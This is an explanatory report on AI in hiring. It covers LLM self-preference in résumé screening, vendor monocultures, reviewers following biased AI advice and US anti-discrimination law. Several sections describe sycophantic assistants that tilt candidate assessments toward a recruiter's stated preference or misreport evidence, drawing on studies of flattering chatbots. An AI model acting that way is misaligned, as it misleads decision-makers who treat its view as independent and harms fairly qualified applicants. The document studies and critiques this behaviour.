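To check whether the model's summaries were better in ways that the adjustment missed, the researchers recruited 18 people to judge a sample. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summaries even when these judges preferred the original.

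The name "self-preference" may be slightly misleading. When models compared their own writing with another model's, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Some of the apparent self-preference may be a general preference for text written by language models.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool had ten résumés, five with summaries written by a human and five with summaries written by the model doing the screening, and the model picked four for interview. Candidates with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those with human summaries. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automotive work.

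The researchers tried two fixes. In the first, they told the model not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they added two much smaller models, which had little or no self-preference, and used the majority's choice.

| Model doing the screening | Bias with no fix | Bias with the instruction | Bias with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
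| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote worked better for all three, but much of its effect may be simple arithmetic. If the two small models had chosen at random, they would have disagreed half the time, and the large model's choice would have decided the result only in those cases. That alone would have halved the bias, to 41% for GPT-4o. The real panels reduced the bias somewhat more than that, but a lower bias doesn't show that they could still recognise a good summary.

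In the main experiment, the models saw only the two summaries, so they had little besides style to judge. A later audit suggests that this lack of information made a big difference. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications out of 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, those by the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above average and those by the least favoured scored 0.53 below. When they also saw the CVs, the most favoured model's advantage fell to 0.12. Some self-preference remained, but it was at most 0.22 points, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none.

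Models wrote every letter in this audit, so the audit can't show how someone who writes their own application would do. But it suggests that the gaps Xu and colleagues measured would have been smaller if the models had read the full résumés.

Even small gaps can keep people off a shortlist. In the worst case that Pagan and colleagues examined, the 25 stronger candidates for a job all wrote their letters with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that people can run free on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. This pushed about two of the stronger candidates out of the top 25. Roughly two more would have dropped out anyway, because adding letters changed the ranking even when everyone used the same model.

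Measurable features of the text explained most of the preferences. The models gave higher scores to letters that closely matched the job advertisement and were easier to read. Once the researchers accounted for features like these, knowing which model had written a letter added almost nothing to the explanation of its score. That is some evidence against the idea that models favour their own work because they recognise it. If Daniel uses a good commercial model to match his letter to the advertisement and Nadia writes hers alone, the company's assistant may prefer his even if it cannot tell where either letter came from.

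### One vendor, many employers

All of these experiments used simulated hiring decisions. The largest body of evidence from real hiring decisions is the data on 4 million applications that Stanford HAI summarised, but it concerns an older kind of tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) identifies the vendor as pymetrics and the period as December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games intended to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. The software did not read résumés or use a language model.

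For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, about 42% of applications did not get a recommendation, so recruiters probably never looked at them.

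Across all jobs, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. US regulators generally look for ratios below 0.8, so they wouldn't flag this one. But the ratio varied widely between jobs. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and 5.3% had one for Asian applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most successful group for each of these jobs, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

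These disparities arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model and the games contained no names or other obvious signs of race. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so the researchers think the true total is higher. They had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. A low ratio also doesn't by itself prove that an employer broke the law.

The study also found that the software rejected 10% of people who applied for four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied for ten from all ten. As a rough comparison, if each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% of people would have been rejected from all four and only about one in 6,000 from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful calculation, using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. Some of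 the repeated rejection occurred because the vendor reused a person's game results for up to 330 days and used 42 of its models for more than one employer.

It is harder to say how much of this came from sharing a vendor. Even unconnected employers would often reject the same people if some applicants were weaker than others. The researchers compared their results with those from applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large US companies, where repeated rejection was no more common than expected by chance. But those applicants were fictitious, and their résumés were designed to be equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to agree about who was weak. The two sets of results would probably have differed even if sharing a vendor had no effect.

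The pymetrics disparities may not come entirely from the software, either. Employers influenced each model mainly by choosing which of their staff would serve as examples. If managers picked employees who resembled one another, the model could have learned that preference and applied it to thousands of applicants. The disparities would then partly reflect an older form of deference to the employer.

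### When a cue meets an existing bias

A recruiter's cue can add to a model's own bias, cancel it or reverse it. Suppose the logistics company runs a matched-candidate test on its assistant, first with no comment from the recruiter and then with the same warm remark about every candidate. The invented scores below show what might happen.

| Situation | Women's average | Men's average | Women's lead |
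|---|---|---|---|
| No remark | 7.2 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| The remark helps women more | 7.7 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| The remark helps men more | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| The remark helps men much more | 7.5 | 7.8 | −0.3 |

The new gap is the original gap plus the differential deference. In the third row, a company that tested its assistant only with the remark would conclude that it treated men and women alike, even though the same praise had raised men's scores more than women's. In the last row, a company that tested only without the remark would expect the assistant to favour women slightly, but with the remark it favours men. If the remark raised everyone's score by the same amount, there would be no differential deference, but women would still be 0.2 ahead.

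Something like the third row happened in Kitahara and Yamaguchi's experiment, where the "fit" wording all but erased non-White candidates' lead.

A model's preference for women is unlikely to balance a recruiter's preference for men, because the two would have to be about the same size for each job and each recruiter. Rozado's models also favoured women more strongly in professions that already employed more women, and carpentry was the only one of the 70 professions where women's lead could have been due to chance. If warehouse management follows the same pattern, Nadia would get the least help in the kind of job where a recruiter is perhaps most likely to picture a man.

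## Do people correct a biased recommendation or adopt it?

Most employers count on a person to catch a model's bias, whether it comes from training or from a recruiter's remarks. The University of Washington cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, and some laws require human oversight. Zhao and Wei describe two studies in which applicants rejected by an AI thought better of the employer if a manager then reviewed the decision. Those studies didn't show that the reviewed decisions were fairer or more accurate.

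### How closely people follow biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States played the recruiter for 16 occupations. Eight were well paid, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and eight poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and their names and memberships of student and heritage societies signalled their race. ChatGPT-4o wrote the work histories, and the researchers used ones that a separate group had rated about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any answer that included him.

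The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control the bias. Participants first chose without advice. They then saw three more sets of candidates in random order, one each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group, while severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderate bias matched how often three real retrieval models had favoured White candidates, or reversed that preference. After exclusions, including some for an error in the set-up, 1,526 choices remained.

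Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick three of the other four, which meant favouring one group by two to one. The table shows how often the favoured group was White.

| Advice | Advice favoured White candidates | Participants did, well-paid jobs | Participants did, poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
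| Moderate bias against White candidates | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

With no advice or neutral advice, people chose White and non-White candidates about equally often. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices matched it almost exactly. When it was severely biased, they resisted a little but still followed it in 85% to 91% of cases.

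The 90% figure means that 90% of the shortlists had two White candidates and one non-White candidate, so a White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and a non-White candidate about 55%. The impact ratio would be 0.58, far below the usual threshold of 0.8.

Participants lost very little by following the advice, because the four candidates were equally good and a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie. They also saw moderately biased advice only once, so they couldn't have noticed a pattern. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers adopt biased recommendations when candidates are close, as Nadia and Daniel are, but not that they would follow an AI that recommended someone clearly worse.

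### Distrust, experience and a test of associations

Biased advice could still sway people who distrusted it. When the advice was severely biased against White candidates, participants who called the recommendations poor still favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs about 45 percentage points less often than when there was no advice.

Some participants said the recommendations were unimportant to their decisions. When severe bias matched the usual stereotype, with White men recommended for the well-paid jobs and other men for the poorly paid ones, these participants' choices moved by only 4 points on average. When the bias went the other way, their choices moved by 49. Wilson and colleagues think the stereotypical bias was easier to spot. That would fit earlier research they cite, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed a bias. These analyses were exploratory,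 and participants rated the recommendations' importance only after making their choices.

Experience of hiring made no detectable difference, and neither did familiarity with AI in hiring or stated beliefs about race and status.

The participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, White faces share a key with high-status words. Some employers use such tests in bias training. The test came before the hiring task in half of the study design and after it in the other half. Taking it first shifted choices by about 13 percentage points away from the stereotype, for instance towards Black candidates for well-paid jobs.

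The claim in the university's summary that bias dropped by 13% is stronger than the data support. The order of the tasks had a significant effect on how differently people treated well-paid and poorly paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was significant. Wilson and colleagues also don't report that the test helped more when the advice was biased, so it may have made people think about stereotypes without making them more sceptical of the AI. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices.

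Wilson and colleagues recruited their participants online, and most had little or no experience of hiring. All the candidates were men, so the results can't show how reviewers would treat advice that favoured Daniel over Nadia. The advice was also a plain recommendation, whereas a hiring assistant usually adds a page of fluent reasons. Those reasons might make the advice more persuasive, or they might give a careful reader something to check.

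### Professional recruiters with more time

A study of recruiters at work, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), gives a more hopeful picture. It analysed 58,765 searches for candidates over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, software compared the advertisement with the CVs in the database and listed 100 people. The recruiter could look at this list or skip it, then search the database by hand. Recruiters usually contacted 15 to 25 candidates. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, and the researchers inferred gender from first names where candidates hadn't stated it.

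The measure of fairness was

ratio = share of available women contacted / share of available men contacted

where 1 means equal treatment and anything lower means that women were less likely to hear about the job.

| Group of candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations, if Jobindex had contacted them automatically | 0.70 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
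| People contacted by recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.85 |
| – those picked from the software's list | 0.79 |
| – those found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software together produce fairer lists than either does alone. That may be right, but recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The software made a list either way, and its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters looked. The overall figure implies a ratio of roughly 0.68 for the others. The two sets of vacancies therefore differed before any recruiter got involved, which could account for much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85.

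The evidence that recruiters corrected the software is stronger, because it comes from the same vacancies. When recruiters picked from the software's list, the ratio rose from 0.71 to 0.79. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps unconsciously, though that would have been hard with gender hidden. Recruiters may instead have judged qualifications better than the software did. The ratio also rose at each step as recruiters went from seeing a CV in the results to opening it and then to contacting the person, which suggests that closer reading helped.

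These figures compare all the women and men in the database, not only those qualified for each job, so a value of 1 isn't necessarily the right target for every vacancy. The study also covers only who heard about each job, so it doesn't show who was hired.

Several things could explain why these recruiters did better than Wilson and colleagues' participants. They did this work for a living, and they could ignore the list or look for other candidates. The software also matched CVs to an advertisement without access to the recruiters' opinions, so a recruiter who consulted it was comparing two separate judgements.

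### How recruiters describe their own reviewing

Recruiters who use language models don't always work under such good conditions. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters in late 2025. Nearly all felt that they made the decisions and that AI handled minor tasks. But many had AI write the job description, the interview questions and the scoring rubric, then summarise the interviews. By the time these recruiters made a decision, AI had already determined what counted as a good candidate and which parts of the interview anyone would read.

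One recruiter put AI summaries of interviews straight into candidates' files for the hiring manager. Full transcripts were available, but people very rarely read them. A director of recruitment described a team that used an AI-written rubric without checking it. Nobody noticed that an item about seventh on the list should never have been there, and the team ranked candidates on it.

Some recruiters had little choice about using these tools. One company had set every department a goal of using more AI, and a director said that companies without it were "gonna die". Others worried about losing the skills a reviewer needs. A junior recruiter was trying to rely less on ChatGPT in case she ever lost access to it, and another said she was just reading from a prompter when she used AI-written screening questions.

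Some recruiters also said they had gone back to relying on "vibe checks" and "gut instinct", because so many applicants now polish their applications with AI that a perfect résumé can look suspicious. Several thought that judging culture fit was the part of their job that AI couldn't take over. If recruiters rely more on instinct, AI tools may strengthen the preferences that recruiters then pass on to the tools.

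Surati and colleagues relied on the recollections of a small group who had agreed to talk about using AI, and didn't observe any hiring decisions. The interviews can show how review goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

One recruiter "almost blindly" advanced the applicants her AI agent had approved, yet she still felt in control because "the bot is only gonna do what I tell the bot to do." An assistant that does exactly what a recruiter wants can save a lot of work, but the recruiter can't use its agreement to check their own judgement.

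### When recruiters review their own opinion

Suppose the recruiter at the logistics company writes "I liked Daniel", and the assistant ranks Daniel first. The recruiter finds the comparison convincing and approves it. This counts as human review, but the recruiter is the person least likely to object because they already preferred Daniel. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' study began without a favourite, so they had less reason to agree with the AI.

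The recruiter may also come away more confident. How much more confident they should be depends on whether the assistant reached its view independently. Say that after the interviews the recruiter puts the chance that Daniel is the better candidate at 0.64. An independent assessor, who picks the better candidate 70% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the recruiter's, also picks Daniel. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

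(0.64 / 0.36) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 4.1, which is a probability of 0.81

We can compare that assessor with two assistants. One always repeats the recruiter's view, while the other repeats it half the time and otherwise judges as well as the independent assessor. The figures are invented, and each is the probability that Daniel is the better candidate once the recruiter has read the assessment.

| Assessor | If it picks Daniel | If it picks Nadia |
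|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Repeats the recruiter half the time | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Always repeats the recruiter | 0.64 | Never happens |

A recruiter who mistakes the last assistant for the first will move from 0.64 to 0.81 without learning anything. The second assistant picks Nadia only when it is judging for itself, so the recruiter should take that disagreement as seriously as an independent opinion, even if the assistant usually defers.

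An assistant can cause this problem without being sycophantic, because even warranted deference makes its assessment less useful as a check. Suppose it has no information that separates the finalists, and the recruiter's remark properly raises its estimate for Daniel from 0.5 to 0.64. If the recruiter treats that 0.64 as a second opinion and combines it with their own, they will count the same interview twice and reach 0.76.

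Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a more general version of this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They imagine a perfectly rational person who tells a chatbot their hypothesis and gets back examples chosen to fit it. If the person mistakes the examples for independent evidence, they become steadily more confident in the hypothesis but, on average, get no closer to the truth. That mistake is enough to cause the effect, even in someone who isn't biased.

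Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". A chatbot gave them a further sequence in each round. With GPT-5.1's ordinary behaviour, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 14.1% when the sequences were chosen to contradict people's guesses and 29.5% when the sequences were unrelated to them. The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as versions instructed to be sycophantic.

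A number puzzle is very different from hiring, but people also seem to misjudge how independent AI advice is on personal matters. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied people who consulted an AI about conflicts with others. According to Batista and Griffiths, participants trusted the sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

### Evidence that sycophantic advice can still help

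*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole loop, and its results are more encouraging. The study gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. None of the decisions involved hiring. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

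The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive participants further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought participants closer together by a smaller amount, but it didn't drive them apart. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people's answers somewhat more accurate.

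Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even slanted advice contains information, and that people who expect a chatbot to flatter them allow for the flattery. Consistent with this, people who seldom used AI moved less towards the other side. At the logistics company, a comparison that leans towards Daniel might still mention Nadia's team of forty, which might make the recruiter reconsider.

This is good evidence that a sycophantic assistant doesn't necessarily make a recruiter's preference more extreme, but it is less reassuring about what happens when someone else reads the assessment. The recruiter knows what they told the assistant and can discount its praise for Daniel, but the operations director receives only the comparison and can't allow for a preference that nobody has mentioned. If the recruiter also says in the meeting that Daniel seemed stronger, the director will hear one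 opinion twice and may think that two assessors agree.

Participants in the experiment also became more confident in their decisions, including in tasks with no correct answer. Advice that challenges people can lower their confidence. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with an AI built to be objective, compared with 3.6% with an ordinary one. They also rated the objective AI as less respectful. Such ratings could tempt a vendor to make its assistant more agreeable, although Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

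No study yet seems to have followed the whole process in hiring, from a recruiter's stated preference to the model's assessment to the choice of candidate. There is some evidence for each step, but the effects could either add up or weaken one another. For instance, the model might shift its assessment only slightly toward the recruiter's preference, and the recruiter might then give that assessment little weight.

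### Where AI assessment beats managers

Employers would not necessarily do better to leave hiring to managers' judgement. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test gave managers a recommendation on each applicant, which they could overrule. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often overruled the test made worse hires. They should have made better ones if they were overruling it because they knew something useful, so Hoffman and colleagues infer that managers often did so because they were biased or mistaken. In an earlier draft, they estimated that testing increased the time new employees stayed by about 15%.

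Language models can also be less influenced than people by how a rating affects the person being rated. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) used data from an experiment in which workers typed out text from hard-to-read images. Human raters saw a worker's results on one page out of ten and estimated the overall score out of 100. When they knew that the rating would set the worker's bonus, they gave about 10 points more for the same result. GPT-5-mini had the same information but did not show this increase. Its average error was about 9 points smaller than the human raters' when there was no bonus and 13 points smaller when there was one.

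The model did much worse without an objective measure. Rilke and Sliwka had it grade short job applications that another copy of the model had written at five levels of quality. It was too generous on an ordinary scale from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", especially to weak applications. Its grades were closer to the intended quality when it saw five applications at once. Most hiring is more like this task than like counting correctly typed words.

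AI may be more useful for gathering evidence than for judging it. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. Zhao and Wei report that the numbers who started work and who stayed at least a month were both 18% higher, with no meaningful difference in productivity among workers with performance records. The AI's interviews were more consistent and produced more relevant information. The experiment covered a single recruitment provider and mostly entry-level service jobs, so its results may have little bearing on hiring an operations manager.

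*Better Together* (2025) describes two further field experiments, in which some recruiters saw a report on an AI interview and others saw only the résumé. Candidates shortlisted with the help of the AI interview passed the final human interview more often, by 17.5 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in the other. Both estimates are imprecise, and the second could be due to chance. The final interviewers didn't know how each candidate had reached them, so they couldn't simply confirm an earlier verdict.

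In all of these studies, the useful information came from applicants taking a test, typing words or answering an interviewer's questions, and nobody told the software which applicants the manager preferred. Hoffman and colleagues' result shows why this matters. If the test had raised an applicant's score whenever a manager said they liked that applicant, managers would have overruled it less often. The companies might have thought the test was working better, while hiring many of the same people they would have hired without it.

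The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed included a chief executive who hadn't wanted to hire an applicant because someone on her team already knew the woman. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who did very well on a take-home task, and the chief executive hired her. If the chief executive had first told ChatGPT about her doubts, it might have left the applicant off the shortlist.

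## How does United States law judge a hiring decision shaped by AI?

Federal law has no separate test for AI in hiring. If the logistics company is in the United States and hires Daniel after its AI assistant ranked him above Nadia, a court would apply the same statutes as if a colleague had written the comparison. The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin and covers employers with at least 15 employees. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act protects disabled people who are qualified for the job.

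Applicants can bring two kinds of claim under these statutes. Disparate treatment means an employer treats a person worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group and the requirements of the job don't justify it. A deferential assistant could lead to either claim, but the two claims require very different evidence.

### What an applicant has to prove

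To claim disparate treatment, Nadia would begin by showing that she belongs to a protected class, that she was qualified, that the employer rejected her, and that it treated a similar person outside the class better (or that something else about the decision suggests discrimination). The US District Court for the Northern District of California lists these four elements in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), an early ruling in a lawsuit over AI screening software. Nadia could probably show all four. The company would then have to give a legitimate reason for choosing Daniel, and she would have to persuade the court that the reason was a pretext or that her sex also played a part.

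The assistant's comparison would help the company at that second stage because it supplies a page of job-related reasons. But the records behind it could help Nadia if her lawyers asked for the prompts, which might show that the assistant ranked her first until the recruiter wrote "I liked Daniel". That would make the company's reasons look weak, but it wouldn't prove sex discrimination. An employer may lawfully prefer a man because he plays in the recruiter's football league, but not because he is a man.

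An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate. According to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, the Supreme Court first recognised the theory in Griggs v. Duke Power in 1971, and Congress added it to Title VII in 1991. Duke Power had required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than White ones, and the company hadn't shown that they were related to the work.

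The burden of proof changes hands twice. The table applies the steps to the "must have played team sports" requirement.

| What someone must prove | Who must prove it | At the logistics company |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes the disparity | The applicants | The requirement removes more women than men |
| The practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity | The employer | People who played team sports run shifts better |
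| Another practice would do less harm and serve the employer as well, but the employer won't adopt it | The applicants | The company could ask for evidence of leading a team |

If the company fails at the second step, it loses, even if everyone involved meant well.

The rules for age are easier on employers, who need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have also held that job applicants, unlike employees, can't bring age claims for disparate impact, though the judge in the screening lawsuit disagreed. Under disability law, a requirement that screens out even one disabled person may be unlawful without any group statistics, unless the employer can justify it. Employers must also make reasonable accommodations, which might include offering another form of assessment to someone who can't play a timed online game.

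### The four-fifths rule

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for management jobs at the company's warehouses over a year, and the assistant shortlists 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The impact ratio is

(42 / 100) / (60 / 100) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. The assistant would have had to shortlist 48 women to reach 0.8.

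Investigators use the four-fifths rule as a screen to decide when to look more closely. A ratio of 0.70 doesn't establish discrimination, because the company may still be able to justify whatever produced the gap, and an applicant can prove disparate treatment without statistics even when the ratio is above 0.8. The ratio also doesn't account for the number of applicants.

| Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio | If the true rates were equal, how often would chance produce a gap this large? |
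|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | Often |
| 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 | About one time in 90 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | Almost never |

In the first row, giving one man's place to a woman would make the rates equal. The gap in the last row passes the four-fifths rule, but it is almost certainly not due to chance and might keep 500 women from getting an interview. The Guidelines allow for both problems, and courts commonly consider statistical significance as well as the ratio.

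### When the model repeats the recruiter's preference

In the simplest case, a recruiter makes the final decision and turns Nadia down partly because she is a woman. That is disparate treatment, whether or not the assistant's analysis supported the decision. The analysis may make the recruiter's motive harder to prove, particularly if it misreports the evidence in the way Roy and colleagues observed.

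The outcome is less clear if the recruiter sincerely believes that Daniel is better and has never noticed a preference for men. In Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins (1989), an accounting firm had refused to make Ann Hopkins a partner, and a partner had advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of stereotyping as evidence of sex discrimination, without requiring proof that the partners disliked women. But courts disagree on how far a claim of intentional discrimination can rest on bias that the decision-maker didn't recognise. Bias would also be hard to prove if the only trace of it were the word "fit".

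Suppose instead that the operations director makes the decision and has no bias against women, but relies on a comparison that the recruiter's remark has skewed. American courts have a doctrine for similar cases, called the "cat's paw" after a fable in which a monkey gets chestnuts by persuading a cat to pull them out of a fire, and the cat gets burned.

The leading case is Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and army reservist, and two of his supervisors resented his military duties. They accused him of breaking workplace rules. A human-resources executive who did not share their hostility reviewed his file, relied on the accusation and fired him. The Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor, acting out of bias, does something intended to cause a dismissal or other penalty, and that act is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause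 of the penalty. The case concerned a statute that protects members of the armed forces, but the Court noted that the statute is similar to Title VII, and lower courts have applied the doctrine in Title VII cases too.

The hospital argued that the executive's own review of the file should protect it, but the Court refused to make that a general rule. If an investigation relies on what the biased supervisor supplied, the supervisor's bias may still have caused the result. This reasoning seems to apply well to a deferential assistant. The logistics company might say that the assistant reviewed both candidates before the director decided, but if the assistant's input included the recruiter's remark, the review wasn't independent of the recruiter.

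Still, this is an analogy, and no court appears to have decided whether bias that passes through a language model satisfies the doctrine. Parts of the test could also be hard to meet. The recruiter must have intended the remark to influence the outcome, which is easier to infer from "rank Daniel first" than from a passing comment. Nadia would also need to show that the remark changed the assessment. At least in principle, this would be easier for her than for Staub, because an expert could run the same comparison many times with and without the remark, which isn't possible with a human intermediary's decision.

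The doctrine also needs a biased person, and there is none if the recruiter gave no opinion and the model marked Nadia down because of her name. A lawyer could argue that this is disparate treatment anyway. In Los Angeles v. Manhart (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer couldn't use women's longer average lifespan to justify making them pay more into a pension fund, although the average was accurate and nobody was hostile to women. But that employer's rule explicitly treated women differently. An employer whose software responds to a name in ways that nobody designed could reply that it never intended to do so. The 2024 ruling suggests that this reply has some force, because the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination on the ground that knowing a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them.

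An impact claim is more natural when the effects appear across many vacancies. The practice at issue might be an instruction to favour "people who fit", a memory that carries old choices into new searches, or the use of the assistant as a whole. Applicants normally have to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, which would be hard when the prompt, the memory and the model all affect the ranking. Title VII lets them treat a decision-making process as one practice if they can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. Whether a recruiter's remarks and a model's response to them count as one practice seems to be another open question.

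The same assistant could expose the company to both kinds of claim. Nadia's rejection would support a disparate treatment claim if she could connect it to her sex. A year of shortlists with a ratio of 0.70 could support a disparate impact claim by many women, even if no one could show why the recruiter liked any particular man.

These protections also apply to men. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that required members of majority groups to produce extra evidence at the start of a disparate treatment claim. An employer whose model favors women, as all 22 models Rozado tested did, can't assume that this bias is legally safe.

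### The ban on adjusting scores by group

It is often unlawful for an employer to close a gap between groups by adjusting their scores. If the company finds that its assistant scores women 0.2 points lower than equally qualified men, it can't simply add 0.2 to every woman's score. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-off scores, or otherwise altering the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

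Congress was reacting to race norming. Some public employment offices had reported applicants' aptitude test results as percentiles within their own racial group, so two people with the same percentile could have quite different raw scores. The ban applies even when the employer is trying to correct a disparity.

It is less clear whether a language model's score for a résumé is an "employment-related test". A cautious employer would assume so. On that assumption, it would also be risky to copy the search that Gharat and colleagues forced to return ten men and ten women, because it picks people partly by sex. They ran the experiment to study bias, not to advise employers.

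Employers have more freedom before they assess anyone. The company could drop the team-sports requirement for all applicants, replace it with evidence of leading a team, or stop putting recruiters' opinions in the prompt. None of these changes gives a person a different score because of sex. Choosing between two versions of a model because one has a smaller racial gap is more contested. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court didn't forbid employers from considering how to make a test fair while designing it.

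The ban doesn't mention age or disability. In fact, an employer may have to change an assessment for a disabled applicant as an accommodation.

### Federal policy since April 2025

The statutes haven't changed, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability under them. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against such liability, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the order directed all agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and directed the attorney general and the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to review pending investigations and lawsuits that relied on the theory. In December 2025, the Justice Department issued a rule that removed this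 liability for organisations receiving federal money.

The EEOC, which enforces Title VII against private employers, decided to stop investigating complaints based on disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected, citing the growing use of AI tools that can contain biases. Motive is especially hard to find when employers use these tools, because software has no motive and the people using it may not know how it reaches its scores.

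In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further and concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. The objection is that an employer who faces liability for unequal results, whatever its intentions, will protect itself by considering race when it hires, which the Justice Department described as pressure to discriminate. The argument is serious, and Ricci shows that employers do sometimes react this way. But an employer can already defend an unequal result by showing that its requirement matters for the job, so an employer with good criteria shouldn't need to balance its hiring by race.

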